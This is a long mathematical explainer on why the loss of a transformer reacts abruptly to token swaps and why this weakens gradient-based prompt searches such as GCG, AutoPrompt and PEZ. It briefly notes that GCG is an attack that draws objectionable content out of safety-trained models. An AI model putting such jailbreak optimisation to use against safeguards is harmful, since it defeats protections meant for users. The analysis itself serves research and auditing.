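# Why a language model's loss changes abruptly under small prompt changes, and what this does to gradient-based prompt search

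## The loss, the embeddings and what "smooth" means here

Gradient-based prompt search is a family of methods for finding a text that makes a language model likely to produce a chosen output. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, called the prompt. Researchers use these searches to find out what a model has learned, which inputs activate some part of its network, or whether its safety training withstands an attack. The methods use derivatives, as neural network training does. They compute a number, the loss, that measures how far the model is from producing the chosen output, and use its derivative with respect to the prompt to decide what to change.

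The derivative often poorly predicts how the loss will change when one of a prompt's discrete tokens is replaced. The loss can change far more than predicted, or in the opposite direction. Some methods let the prompt vary continuously during optimisation, but they have the same problem at the end, when the result has to be converted back to text. People often summarise these problems by saying that the loss is "not smooth". This can mean that the loss lacks any of at least four different properties, but taken literally, the loss of a transformer built from the usual smooth components has all four. Working out what is still true in the complaint requires tracing how the model computes a loss from a prompt.

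### From a prompt to a loss

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used prompts such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." to study how models respond to unreadable text. A tokenizer first splits a prompt into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of mostly word fragments, plus common whole words and single characters. The next steps depend on the architecture, which for most language models is the transformer. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives short pseudocode for the whole computation.

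The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix $E$, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. The model (here GPT-2) adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. In the attention step, every position compares itself with the positions before it by inner products, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes in a weighted average of what those positions hold. In the feed-forward step, each position goes separately through two matrix multiplications with a bent curve, the activation function, between them. A normalisation before each step rescales the vectors to a standard mean and spread. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into $V$ numbers, one for each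 token that could come next. These are the logits $z$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The search fixes a target, a sequence of $m$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ that it wants the model to produce after the prompt $x$. The model gives the first target token some probability after the prompt, the second some probability after the prompt and the first target token, and so on. The product of these is the probability of the whole target, and minus its logarithm is the target loss:

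$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

This quantity is also called the cross-entropy of the target. Suppose the target after the gardening prompt is "Use a fork", each word is one token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The target then has probability 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. If a change to the prompt cuts the first probability a hundredfold and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss rises by 4.6. Some programs divide the sum by $m$, which rescales the loss for a given target but does not change the order of the prompts.

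The model's weights stay frozen and only the prompt changes. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so the target loss is defined on a set of isolated points, where words like "continuous" aren't useful. They become useful when we extend the loss to freely varying embeddings. We can do this because the network after the lookup accepts any vectors of the right size, whether or not they are the embeddings of tokens.

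### Four properties

A function is continuous if it has no jumps, so a small enough change in input makes the change in output as small as we like. It is differentiable if it also has a gradient at every point, and the error of the gradient's linear prediction shrinks faster than the length of the move. The absolute value function is continuous but not differentiable at zero, where it has a kink. The original transformer had such kinks because its activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Continuity and differentiability both describe moves that shrink towards zero, so neither implies anything about a move of a definite length, such as replacing a token.

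The Lipschitz property does concern such moves. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gives the standard definition: a function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ with

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of inputs, and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. The local version considers only points arbitrarily close to one input. Where $f$ is differentiable, the local constant is the norm of the derivative, which for a loss is simply the length of the gradient. So the Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function gets.

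Smoothness, as people who work on optimisation use the word, is a condition on the gradient. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) calls a function $L$-smooth if it is differentiable and its gradient is itself Lipschitz with constant $L$:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

For a function with second derivatives, this condition means that its curvature is bounded. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the condition is useful because the gradient then gives a reliable local linear approximation. The error of this approximation is at most $\frac{L}{2}$ times the square of the distance moved.

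Steepness and smoothness are separate properties. A steep loss need not mislead a gradient method, but one whose slope keeps changing will. The function $1000x$ is very steep, with $K=1000$, but its slope never changes, so $L=0$ and the gradient exactly predicts the effect of a move of any length. The function $\sin(100x)/100$ is never steeper than 1 and stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its $L$ is 100. Its slope is $+1$ at $x=0$ and $-1$ at $x\approx 0.031$, so a search that relies on the gradient at $x=0$ over a distance of 0.03 ends up going the wrong way.

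There is also a trap in the vocabulary, because mathematicians outside optimisation often use "smooth" to mean infinitely differentiable. In that sense *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (2024) proves that every transformer with a smooth activation function is smooth. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) proves something stronger about the logits as a function of the input vectors: they are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. The proof goes component by component. Matrix products and additions are analytic, and so are the softmax and the activation functions GELU and SiLU, which look like ReLU with the kink rounded off. Normalisation is the one delicate part. It divides by the spread of a vector's entries, which is zero when all the entries are equal, and the proof therefore needs the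 small positive constant that practical versions add to the variance before they take the square root. (The pseudocode of Phuong and Hutter leaves this constant out.)

For a model of this kind, the target loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere in the embeddings. The vocabulary is finite, so all its embeddings fit inside some closed ball, and the first and second derivatives of an analytic function are bounded on any closed ball. For prompts of a fixed length, the target loss therefore also has a finite Lipschitz constant and a finite $L$ throughout the region containing the token embeddings.

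Calling the loss "not smooth" makes sense only if it means that $L$ is too large for the gradient to be useful over the distance a search has to cover, which denies the fourth meaning in its quantitative form. If the linear prediction is good to a distance of 0.01 and the nearest other token is at a distance of 1, the gradient is correct but nearly useless for choosing a replacement. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that suits this problem, the norm of the second derivative divided by the norm of the gradient (with a tiny constant added to the divisor). Multiplying the loss by ten leaves this ratio practically unchanged, and the inverse of the ratio is a length that can be compared with the distance between two tokens. They developed the measure for networks without attention layers, but the definition applies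 to any loss that has second derivatives.

### Cross-entropy is gentle in the logits

The logarithm does not make the loss steep in the target's logit $z_t$, even when the target is improbable. The slope of $-\log p_t$ with respect to $p_t$ is $-1/p_t$, which is minus one million for a token with a probability of one in a million, and a search starts from improbable targets. But the search can change $p_t$ only through the logits, and raising $z_t$ changes $p_t$ at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$. Multiplying the two slopes cancels the factor $1/p_t$ and leaves $-(1-p_t)$, whose magnitude is at most 1.

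The full calculation is hardly longer. For one target token the loss in terms of the logits is $\ell(z) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - z_t$. Its gradient, which *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses as a starting point, is

$$\nabla_z \ell = p - y,$$

where $y$ is the one-hot vector of the target, with a 1 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. The squared length of this vector is $(1-p_t)^2$ plus the sum of the squares of all the other probabilities. Those others add up to $1-p_t$, so the sum of their squares is at most $(1-p_t)^2$. Hence

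$$\|p-y\| \le \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_t) \le \sqrt{2}.$$

Lowering a token's loss from 10 to 1 requires moving the logits a distance of at least $9/\sqrt2$, or about 6.4.

The curvature is also bounded, by 1/2. The matrix of second derivatives is $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, and along a unit vector $v$ it gives $\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - (\sum_i p_i v_i)^2$, which is the variance of the entries of $v$ drawn with probabilities $p$. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses this to prove the bound. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the squared range is at most 2 and the curvature at most 1/2. A vocabulary of two tokens with equal probabilities attains the bound. Nair derives the same constant from the softmax, whose derivative is this matrix, and points out that many earlier analyses used the looser value of 1. For a target of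 $m$ tokens, the loss is a sum of terms with separate sets of logits, so the bound on the gradient grows to $\sqrt{2m}$ while the bound on the curvature stays at 1/2.

So the loss function on top of the network cannot produce abrupt changes from small changes of the logits. Any abruptness must come from the map that leads from embeddings to logits. The chain rule shows by what route. *Fast Gauss-Newton* writes the following identity for a network's weights, and it has the same form for an embedding $e$:

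$$\nabla_e^2\,\ell = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J + \sum_{c}(p_c-y_c)\,\nabla_e^2 z_c.$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the embedding. The first term is at most $\tfrac12\|J\|^2$, so its bound grows with the square of the network's steepness. Even the final matrix multiplication affects the curvature, since *Entropy Meets Importance* shows that passing back through a linear projection multiplies the bound by the squared norm of the projection's matrix. The second term sums the curvatures of the individual logits, each weighted by the difference between the model's probability and the target.

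The balance between the two terms shifts as a search proceeds. Suppose the model starts out almost certain of some token other than the target. The matrix in the middle of the first term is then close to zero, and the loss is almost linear in the logits, with a slope near $\sqrt2$. The weights in the second term are as large as they can be. Unless $J$ is enormous, the error in the linear prediction at that stage comes from the curvature of the network itself. Near success, when $p$ is close to $y$, both terms shrink.

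### One score for every token

A search over tokens needs to turn the gradient into a preference among tokens. Let $x_i$ be the one-hot vector that marks which token stands at position $i$, and let $E$ have one row per token. The lookup is then a matrix product, $e_i = E^\top x_i$, and nothing in the computation requires $x_i$ to be one-hot. One can differentiate with respect to it as with respect to anything else. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the target loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$. The chain rule gives

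$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = E\,g_i, \qquad\text{so that the entry for token } v \text{ is } E_v\cdot g_i .$$

This one-hot gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which is the inner product of the token's embedding with the embedding gradient $g_i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the embedding by $E_b - E_a$, so the linear prediction of the change in loss is $(E_b-E_a)\cdot g_i$. The $E_a$ term is the same for every candidate, so we can rank candidates by their entries alone, and the token with the lowest entry has the lowest predicted loss. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) ranks tokens by the same inner product, with the sign reversed because it maximises a log-probability.

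The one-hot gradient is appealing because it scores every one-token change to a prompt with roughly the compute of one forward and one backward pass. A 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 600,000 such changes, and evaluating each would take a separate run of the model.

Suppose embeddings are two-dimensional, the current token is at $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5,-1)$. A candidate at $(0,1)$ has a predicted change in loss of −1.5. A candidate at $(-4,3)$, about four times as far away, has a predicted change of −5.5 and so ranks higher. But if the current loss is 2.3, as in the gardening example, it cannot fall by 5.5, because minus the logarithm of a probability is never negative. The linear formula has no such lower limit, and along any direction in which it predicts a fall, it predicts a larger one for a candidate farther away.

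### Two ways to search

Token-swap search works only with real text. At each step it uses the one-hot gradient to propose single-token replacements, runs the model on a number of them, and keeps the prompt with the best true loss. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on safety-trained models. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes it as consistently successful at bringing out objectionable content. Most of the method comes from earlier, non-adversarial work. Shin and colleagues used it to probe what a model knows without retraining it. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the model RoBERTa reached 91.4% with a searched prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one. Melamed and colleagues used GCG to rebuild prompts from their outputs. For the gardening prompt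 it found a garbled string whose outputs matched the original's much more closely than those of a sensible paraphrase by GPT-4 (a divergence of 3.7 against 19.4). Thompson and colleagues used it for feature visualisation, the search for inputs that excite a chosen unit inside the network. One unit in the model Pythia-12B responded to phrases like "for example", and the search found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a scan of ordinary text would rarely turn up. The search often gets stuck, however. Over 60 runs on that unit from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Newer work in the same line includes *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for searches of this kind, and *ADAPT* (2026). In the *ADAPT* experiments, heavier penalties on incoherent text made the results worse, although one hope was that such a penalty would keep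 the search out of sharp local minima.

The other family of methods first relaxes the problem, replacing the choice of a token with a continuous vector or a mixture of tokens so that ordinary gradient descent applies. It then rounds the result back to real tokens, for instance by taking the nearest embedding. Prompt tuning adapts a frozen model to a task by placing a soft prompt, a few freely optimised vectors, in front of the input, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the rounding. Text is needed when the prompt has to be readable, or has to work on another model or through an interface that accepts only words. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) address such cases in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous prompt but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens, and they used it to find short texts that make an image generator reproduce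 the content of a given picture. They also cite an earlier finding that simply rounding a well-trained soft prompt degrades it badly. In feature visualisation, attempts at relaxation had failed on the model BERT and had moderate success on smaller models. Attackers have tried relaxation too, and in early 2024 Thompson and colleagues still judged optimisation in embedding space to be challenging.

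An attack and an audit use the same mathematics with different targets, so an explanation of why the gradient misleads one should also hold for the other. There are three possible explanations. The transformer may be steep, so that a small change in an embedding causes a large change in the logits. The tokens may be too far apart, so that a gradient that is accurate near the current prompt is no longer useful at another token's embedding. Or the objective may be badly chosen, so that the probability of one fixed wording is a poor guide to the behaviour the searcher wants, even if the gradient describes that probability accurately.

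## The view that the transformer itself is steep

The simplest explanation for a misleading gradient is that the network between the embeddings and the logits is very steep. The target loss has a finite Lipschitz constant over the region that contains the token embeddings, but that constant can still be enormous. Mathematical results on attention, normalisation and depth suggest that it might be enormous in a transformer. The case for steepness is good for single components but weaker for a whole trained model processing ordinary text.

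### Why attention has no global bound

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that the standard attention step has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be any vectors. The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension, where each of $N$ positions holds a single number $x_j$. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the score $a\,x_i x_j$, where the constant $a$ comes from the learned weights. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $P_{ij}$, and the output at position $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$.

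Suppose $x_i$ is zero. All the scores are then zero and every position gets the weight $1/N$. Moving $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the score of position $j$ by $a\delta x_j$, and the softmax changes its weight by $a\delta P_{ij}(x_j-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average. The effect on the output is

$$a\,\delta\sum_j P_{ij}\,(x_j-\bar x)\,x_j \;=\; a\,\delta\,\operatorname{Var}(x),$$

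plus a further $\delta/N$ because $x_i$ is itself one of the numbers in the average. So the slope contains the variance of the attended numbers. Doubling all of the numbers quadruples the variance, which has no upper limit, and so no single constant can cover every input. Kim and colleagues show that the same thing happens with vectors, and that adding bias terms to the scores doesn't help.

A smaller example shows what this does to a gradient. Let a position with the value $x$, the query, attend to two fixed positions, the keys, at $+R$ and $-R$ on a line. (The query leaves itself out of the average.) Its output is

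$$\frac{R\,e^{aRx}-R\,e^{-aRx}}{e^{aRx}+e^{-aRx}} \;=\; R\tanh(aRx),$$

and the slope at $x=0$ is $aR^2$. With $a=1$ and $R=10$ the slope is 100, and moving the query by 0.02 moves the output by about 2.

The softmax doesn't cause this, since its own Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. When Nair perturbed real attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3, the largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4999 and 0.4995. In the example, moving the query by $\delta$ moves the pair of scores by $\sqrt2\,aR\delta$. The softmax halves this, and averaging the values $+R$ and $-R$ multiplies it by $\sqrt2\,R$. The output therefore moves by $aR^2\delta$, with one factor of $R$ coming from the scores and the other from the values.

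A steep slope doesn't necessarily make a gradient misleading, but attention's output is an average of values, so it can't leave their range, and a very steep slope must soon flatten out. In the example the output stays between −10 and 10. At $x=0$, the gradient predicts that moving the query by 1 will change the output by 100, but the true change is 10. At $x=1$ the error is the opposite, because the slope is less than one millionth even though moving the query to $-1$ would change the output from 10 to −10. The slope's rate of change reaches about $0.77\,a^2R^3$, or 770 here, so it grows faster with $R$ than the maximum slope does. This is the best argument for the view, because it connects steepness to the kind of error that a token search makes.

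### Longer prompts

A real prompt has many positions, and a change to one of them can affect the attention output at all the others. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how much this matters when every vector has a length of at most $R$. For $n$ positions and a single attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side), they proved that the Lipschitz constant is at most

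$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here $V$ is the matrix that turns attended vectors into outputs, $A$ is the matrix used to compute the scores and corresponds to $a$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. When $\|A\|R^2$ is large, the bound is roughly $3.5\,\|V\|\|A\|R^2\sqrt n$. This is the slope from the two-key example with an extra factor that grows as the square root of the prompt's length. The $\sqrt n$ arises when a large share of the positions attend to the same token. Changing that token then changes all their outputs, and the length of the combined change grows with the square root of the number of those positions.

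The bound goes to infinity with $n$, so Castin and colleagues also give one that doesn't depend on the length:

$$\|V\|\,\big(1+3\|A\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The length-free bound is far looser for any prompt that people use. If $\|V\|=1$ and $\|A\|R^2=100$, the bound for a prompt of 100 tokens is about 3,500, while the length-free bound is about $10^{89}$. The exponential can't be improved much, because some inputs have a local Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially in $R^2$. These inputs consist of a single vector on one side and a cluster on the other, which must contain exponentially many vectors.

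Castin and colleagues ran passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles through BERT and GPT-2, and computed the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, well below the worst-case rate of $\sqrt n$. Going from 2 tokens to 100 multiplies $n^{1/4}$ by 2.7 and $\sqrt n$ by 7.1. In the pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the vectors that reach its attention layers also get longer in longer passages. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed. The exception matters because a pretrained GPT-2 is much closer to the models people search than one with random weights.

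They could also construct inputs that reach the square-root rate. For BERT, the input vectors were about as long as those from real text, but for the random GPT-2 they had to be much longer (100 against 27.7). They built the inputs by hand from the eigenvectors of $A$, because gradient ascent on the local constant gave poor results. The inputs are vectors fed straight into an attention layer, and nobody has shown that any text would produce them.

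### Small vectors and many layers

Normalisation can amplify changes too. The most common version, LayerNorm, acts on each position's vector separately:

$$\operatorname{norm}(x) = g\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}+b.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Normalisation removes a shift of the whole vector and most of any stretching, but it multiplies every other change by $g/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. With $g=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, this factor is about 1 when $\sigma=1$, about 95 when $\sigma=0.01$, and at most about 316. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the factor as diverging as $\sigma$ goes to zero, which is exactly true only without $\epsilon$. In many models the first normalisation acts directly on the sum of the token and position vectors,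 so if these embeddings are small, it enlarges changes to them.

Stacking layers can multiply their steepness. The composition of two functions with Lipschitz constants $K_1$ and $K_2$ has a constant of at most $K_1K_2$. A transformer adds the output of each step to its input, so a step with constant $L$ contributes a factor of $1+L$ to this bound. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) sets this out in its appendix. A 12-layer model has 24 such steps. If each has $L=0.1$, the product is about 10. With $L=1$ it is about 17 million, and with $L=100$, the slope in the two-key example, it is about $10^{48}$. On these figures, a gentle transformer would need more explaining than a very steep one.

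### Irregular points among the tokens

Another argument for instability is based on how the token embeddings are arranged. Researchers often assume the manifold hypothesis, which says that data lie on or near a smooth surface inside the space of all possible vectors. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this for the embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of it. On a smooth surface of dimension $D$, this count grows like $r^D$, so it follows a straight line with slope $D$ on logarithmic axes. A significant change of slope at a short distance means that the surface has a corner, a pinch or very high curvature around that token. They found such changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia, or about one token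 in a thousand.

They argue that prompts containing these tokens will produce less stable responses, and support this with a theorem about how the irregularities pass through the network. Suppose the tokens lie inside some smooth surface of dimension $d$, an embedding has $\ell$ entries, and the context holds $w$ tokens. If we collect more than $2wd/\ell$ output tokens, but no more than $w$, then a generic transformer carries the whole space of prompts into its outputs without merging points or removing corners. Whether a model meets this condition depends on $d$, and the estimate of $d$ changes with the distance used to measure it. With the short-distance estimates, Mistral and Pythia meet the condition, while GPT-2 narrowly fails because it would need 1,038 output tokens and its context holds 1,024. With the long-distance estimates, all four models meet it.

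The theorem doesn't show that the network is steep. A map can preserve every corner of a shape while shrinking it a thousandfold, so a corner among the embeddings could be tiny by the time it reaches the output. The gradient also describes the loss in the full space of vectors, not just on the surface where the tokens lie, and in that space a transformer with smooth components has no corners. Irregular points can affect which tokens are close to each other, but they don't determine how the loss curves between them. Robinson and colleagues didn't measure responses, and they leave the effect of irregular tokens on responses to future experiments. Even if those experiments come out as they expect, an effect at one token in a thousand wouldn't explain why gradients mislead a search in general.

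### What normalisation does to the unboundedness theorem

The theorem of Kim and colleagues requires vectors of unlimited size, which the attention layers of a real transformer never receive. Kim and colleagues point out that attention does have a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, though the constant depends on the bound. Castin and colleagues explain that normalisation bounds the inputs in practice. Whether a model normalises before each attention step or after the previous one, the vectors that reach attention lie on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the learned weights. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, add that the space of real inputs is finite and therefore bounded. This argument covers a search over tokens. A relaxed search can make its vectors arbitrarily large, but they are still normalised before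 they reach attention.

So attention is at worst locally steep, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also describes it. How steep it can get depends on the size of $R$, and the normalised vectors aren't short. In the GPT-2 with random weights, their average length was 27.7, the square root of the model's 768 dimensions, and in the two BERT models it was about 15.5 and 21.5. Castin and colleagues also report a quantity that combines $R^2$ with the eigenvalues of $A$ and corresponds roughly to $aR^2$ in the two-key example. For real text in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, this quantity is roughly 100 to 1,000. The slope of 100 in the example is therefore at the low end of what a real attention head could reach if the vectors lined up in the worst way.

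Even with normalisation, a query can score zero against both keys, as the zero query does where the example is steepest. This is because in many dimensions a query of full length can be at right angles to the line on which the keys lie. Normalisation replaces the theorem's infinite steepness with a finite value that may still be large.

Balasundaram and colleagues use the bounded inputs to argue the opposite, that similar embeddings must lead to similar predictions. If the map from token embeddings to the vector at the final position has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, and no unembedding vector is longer than $L$, then two prompts whose embeddings are a distance $D$ apart give next-token distributions with a divergence of at most $2LL_fD$. But $L_f$ is a product over layers, and they don't compute it for a transformer. Their experiments test the idea on much simpler models that predict each word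 from only the word before it. Borrowing statistics from neighbours in GPT-2's embedding space improved these models, which shows that nearby tokens tend to have similar continuations in real text, but not how steep GPT-2 is.

### Products of bounds overstate the steepness

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the network's true constant only if each layer is steepest in exactly the direction in which the previous layer's output moves. Nothing makes the layers of a trained network line up this way. For ordinary feed-forward networks, Castin and colleagues cite several findings that theoretical bounds are much larger than the actual constants.

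The best evidence for transformers comes from Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They changed the attention step and how layers add their outputs, removed layer normalisation, and limited the size of every weight matrix throughout training, so that they could always compute a Lipschitz bound for the whole model. A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on text by Shakespeare. A 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. They had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$ to match the unconstrained model's accuracy.

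That number is only an upper limit on steepness, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation (a number inside the network) was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. They also trained two small image classifiers that had the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,600, so a high bound need not be something the task requires. The bound was still somewhat informative, because the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they perturbed the images.

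The weak result at a bound of 10 is harder to interpret, because the accuracy figures alone can't separate two explanations. Predicting language well may require a steep function. Or the training methods may be too restrictive, since keeping a product of worst cases below 10 forces the network to be much flatter on actual text than the bound requires.

Any useful model must be somewhat steep. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and 0.001 after "The capital of Spain is". The loss on the target "Paris" then differs by 6.8 between the two prompts. Since the loss has a slope of at most $\sqrt2$ in the logits, the logits must differ by at least 4.8. If the embeddings of the two country names are a distance of 1 apart, the network must have an average slope of at least 4.8 between them. This required slope is far smaller than $10^{264}$.

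### Typical prompts and the bias towards low sensitivity

A worst-case bound is also a poor guide to the steepness at the prompts a search visits. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound on the local steepness of attention that depends on how a position distributes its weights. If the largest weight is $p_1$ and the second largest $p_2$, the softmax contributes a factor of at most $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$. This reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two positions share the weight equally, as at $x=0$ in the two-key example. It is close to zero when one position takes nearly all the weight or when many positions share it evenly. Even sharing doesn't guarantee a small slope, however, because the bound also contains the squared size of the whole input matrix, which can grow with the number of positions. With fifty keys at $+R$ and fifty at $-R$,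 no weight exceeds 0.01 at $x=0$, but the slope is still $aR^2$. Yudin and colleagues checked their bound on vision transformers, so their results don't show how often language models come close to the steep case.

Work on much simpler inputs, strings of zeros and ones, suggests that transformers tend towards functions that react little to single changes. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with random weights to LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input step by step. The transformers were much more likely to compute functions of very low sensitivity, but with the usual ways of setting initial weights, both networks had low sensitivity and the difference was smaller.

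*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has, with probability one, some strings at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The result applies only loosely to trained models. It predicts that transformers should be practically unable to learn a function called FIRST, but in the paper's experiments they learn it at practical input lengths. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) gives some evidence that the bias toward insensitivity survives training, reporting that transformers trained on noisy inputs can get stuck because of it.

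Flipping a bit is a reasonable stand-in for replacing a token, so these results are evidence against the idea that every small edit sharply changes a transformer's output. But they don't show that its gradients are useful. A function can be flat almost everywhere and very steep in a few places, as $R\tanh(aRx)$ is for large $R$. Its average sensitivity is low because most changes barely affect its output, and the gradient on the flat parts gives almost no information about where the steep part is. Such a function may be harder to search than one that is moderately steep throughout.

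The theory can't determine how steep a trained model is at an actual prompt, so researchers have to measure this by making small changes to the embeddings. The measured value means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose someone multiplies every embedding by 10, then divides by 10 immediately after the lookup. The model gives exactly the same output for every text, and its Lipschitz constant with respect to the embeddings is ten times smaller. But the tokens are also ten times farther apart, so the gradient predicts the effect of a token swap exactly as well as before.

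## The view that tokens lie too far apart for the gradient

A gradient-based token search can fail even when the loss is smooth around every prompt, because a search over real text can't make small changes to an embedding. It has to replace one token with another, and even the nearest alternative is some distance away. On this view, the gradient is accurate for small changes to an embedding, but searches use it to predict the effect of much larger ones.

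The people who build these searches know that the gradient poorly predicts how a token swap will change the loss. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call it "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap, and attribute the error to the gap between a continuous gradient and a discrete choice of token. GCG therefore also runs the model on 512 candidates at each step, which takes up most of its time.

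### What the linear prediction leaves out

Let $\Delta = E_b - E_a$ be the difference between the new token's embedding and the old one's, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Taylor's theorem gives the exact change in loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(b)-\mathcal{L}(a) \;=\; g_i\cdot\Delta \;+\; \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta^\top H(E_a+t\Delta)\,\Delta\;dt.$$

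The first term is the linear prediction from the one-hot gradient. The integral is the remainder, which the ranking leaves out. It adds up the curvature along the straight line between the two embeddings, which passes through vectors that are not token embeddings. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, the remainder is at most $\frac L2\|\Delta\|^2$. So for candidates in the same direction, doubling the distance doubles the prediction and quadruples this bound on the error.

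The direction of the swap matters as well. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and the gradient, the prediction is certain to have the right sign only when

$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{2\,\|g_i\|\,|\cos\theta|}{L}.$$

Continuous gradient descent moves straight along the gradient, so $|\cos\theta|=1$, but a token swap has to move to another token's embedding, whatever direction that is in. In the 768 dimensions of a small GPT-2, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, and the best of 50,000 random directions reaches only about 0.15. Token embeddings aren't random, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that even a well-chosen swap has about 98% of its squared length at right angles to the gradient. This perpendicular part adds nothing to the linear prediction, but it can add a great deal to the remainder.

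In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same expansion to explain why the ranking fails, and they add a penalty on distant candidates to correct it. They write the remainder as $o(\|\Delta\|)$, which means only that it shrinks faster than the distance as the distance goes to zero. This holds for every differentiable function and doesn't determine the error at any particular token. The quadratic bound gives only an upper limit on the error, so a distant token in a flat direction can have a much smaller remainder than a close one in a sharply curved direction.

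### A smooth loss that misleads

Consider an invented loss with a single variable,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = 5 - 2x + 0.2\sin(40x),$$

where the current token is at $x=0$ and a candidate is at $x=1$. The loss falls by 2 per unit of distance, apart from a ripple that never adds or removes more than 0.2. Its slope is $-2+8\cos(40x)$, which at $x=0$ is $+6$. The linear prediction for the candidate is therefore $5+6=11$, while its true loss is $5-2+0.2\sin 40\approx 3.15$. The gradient predicts that the swap will more than double the loss, but the swap cuts it by over a third.

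A second candidate at $x=-1$ makes the ranking worse. Its predicted loss is $-1$, which is impossible, and its true loss is about 6.85. A search that followed the ranking would prefer it to the candidate at $x=1$.

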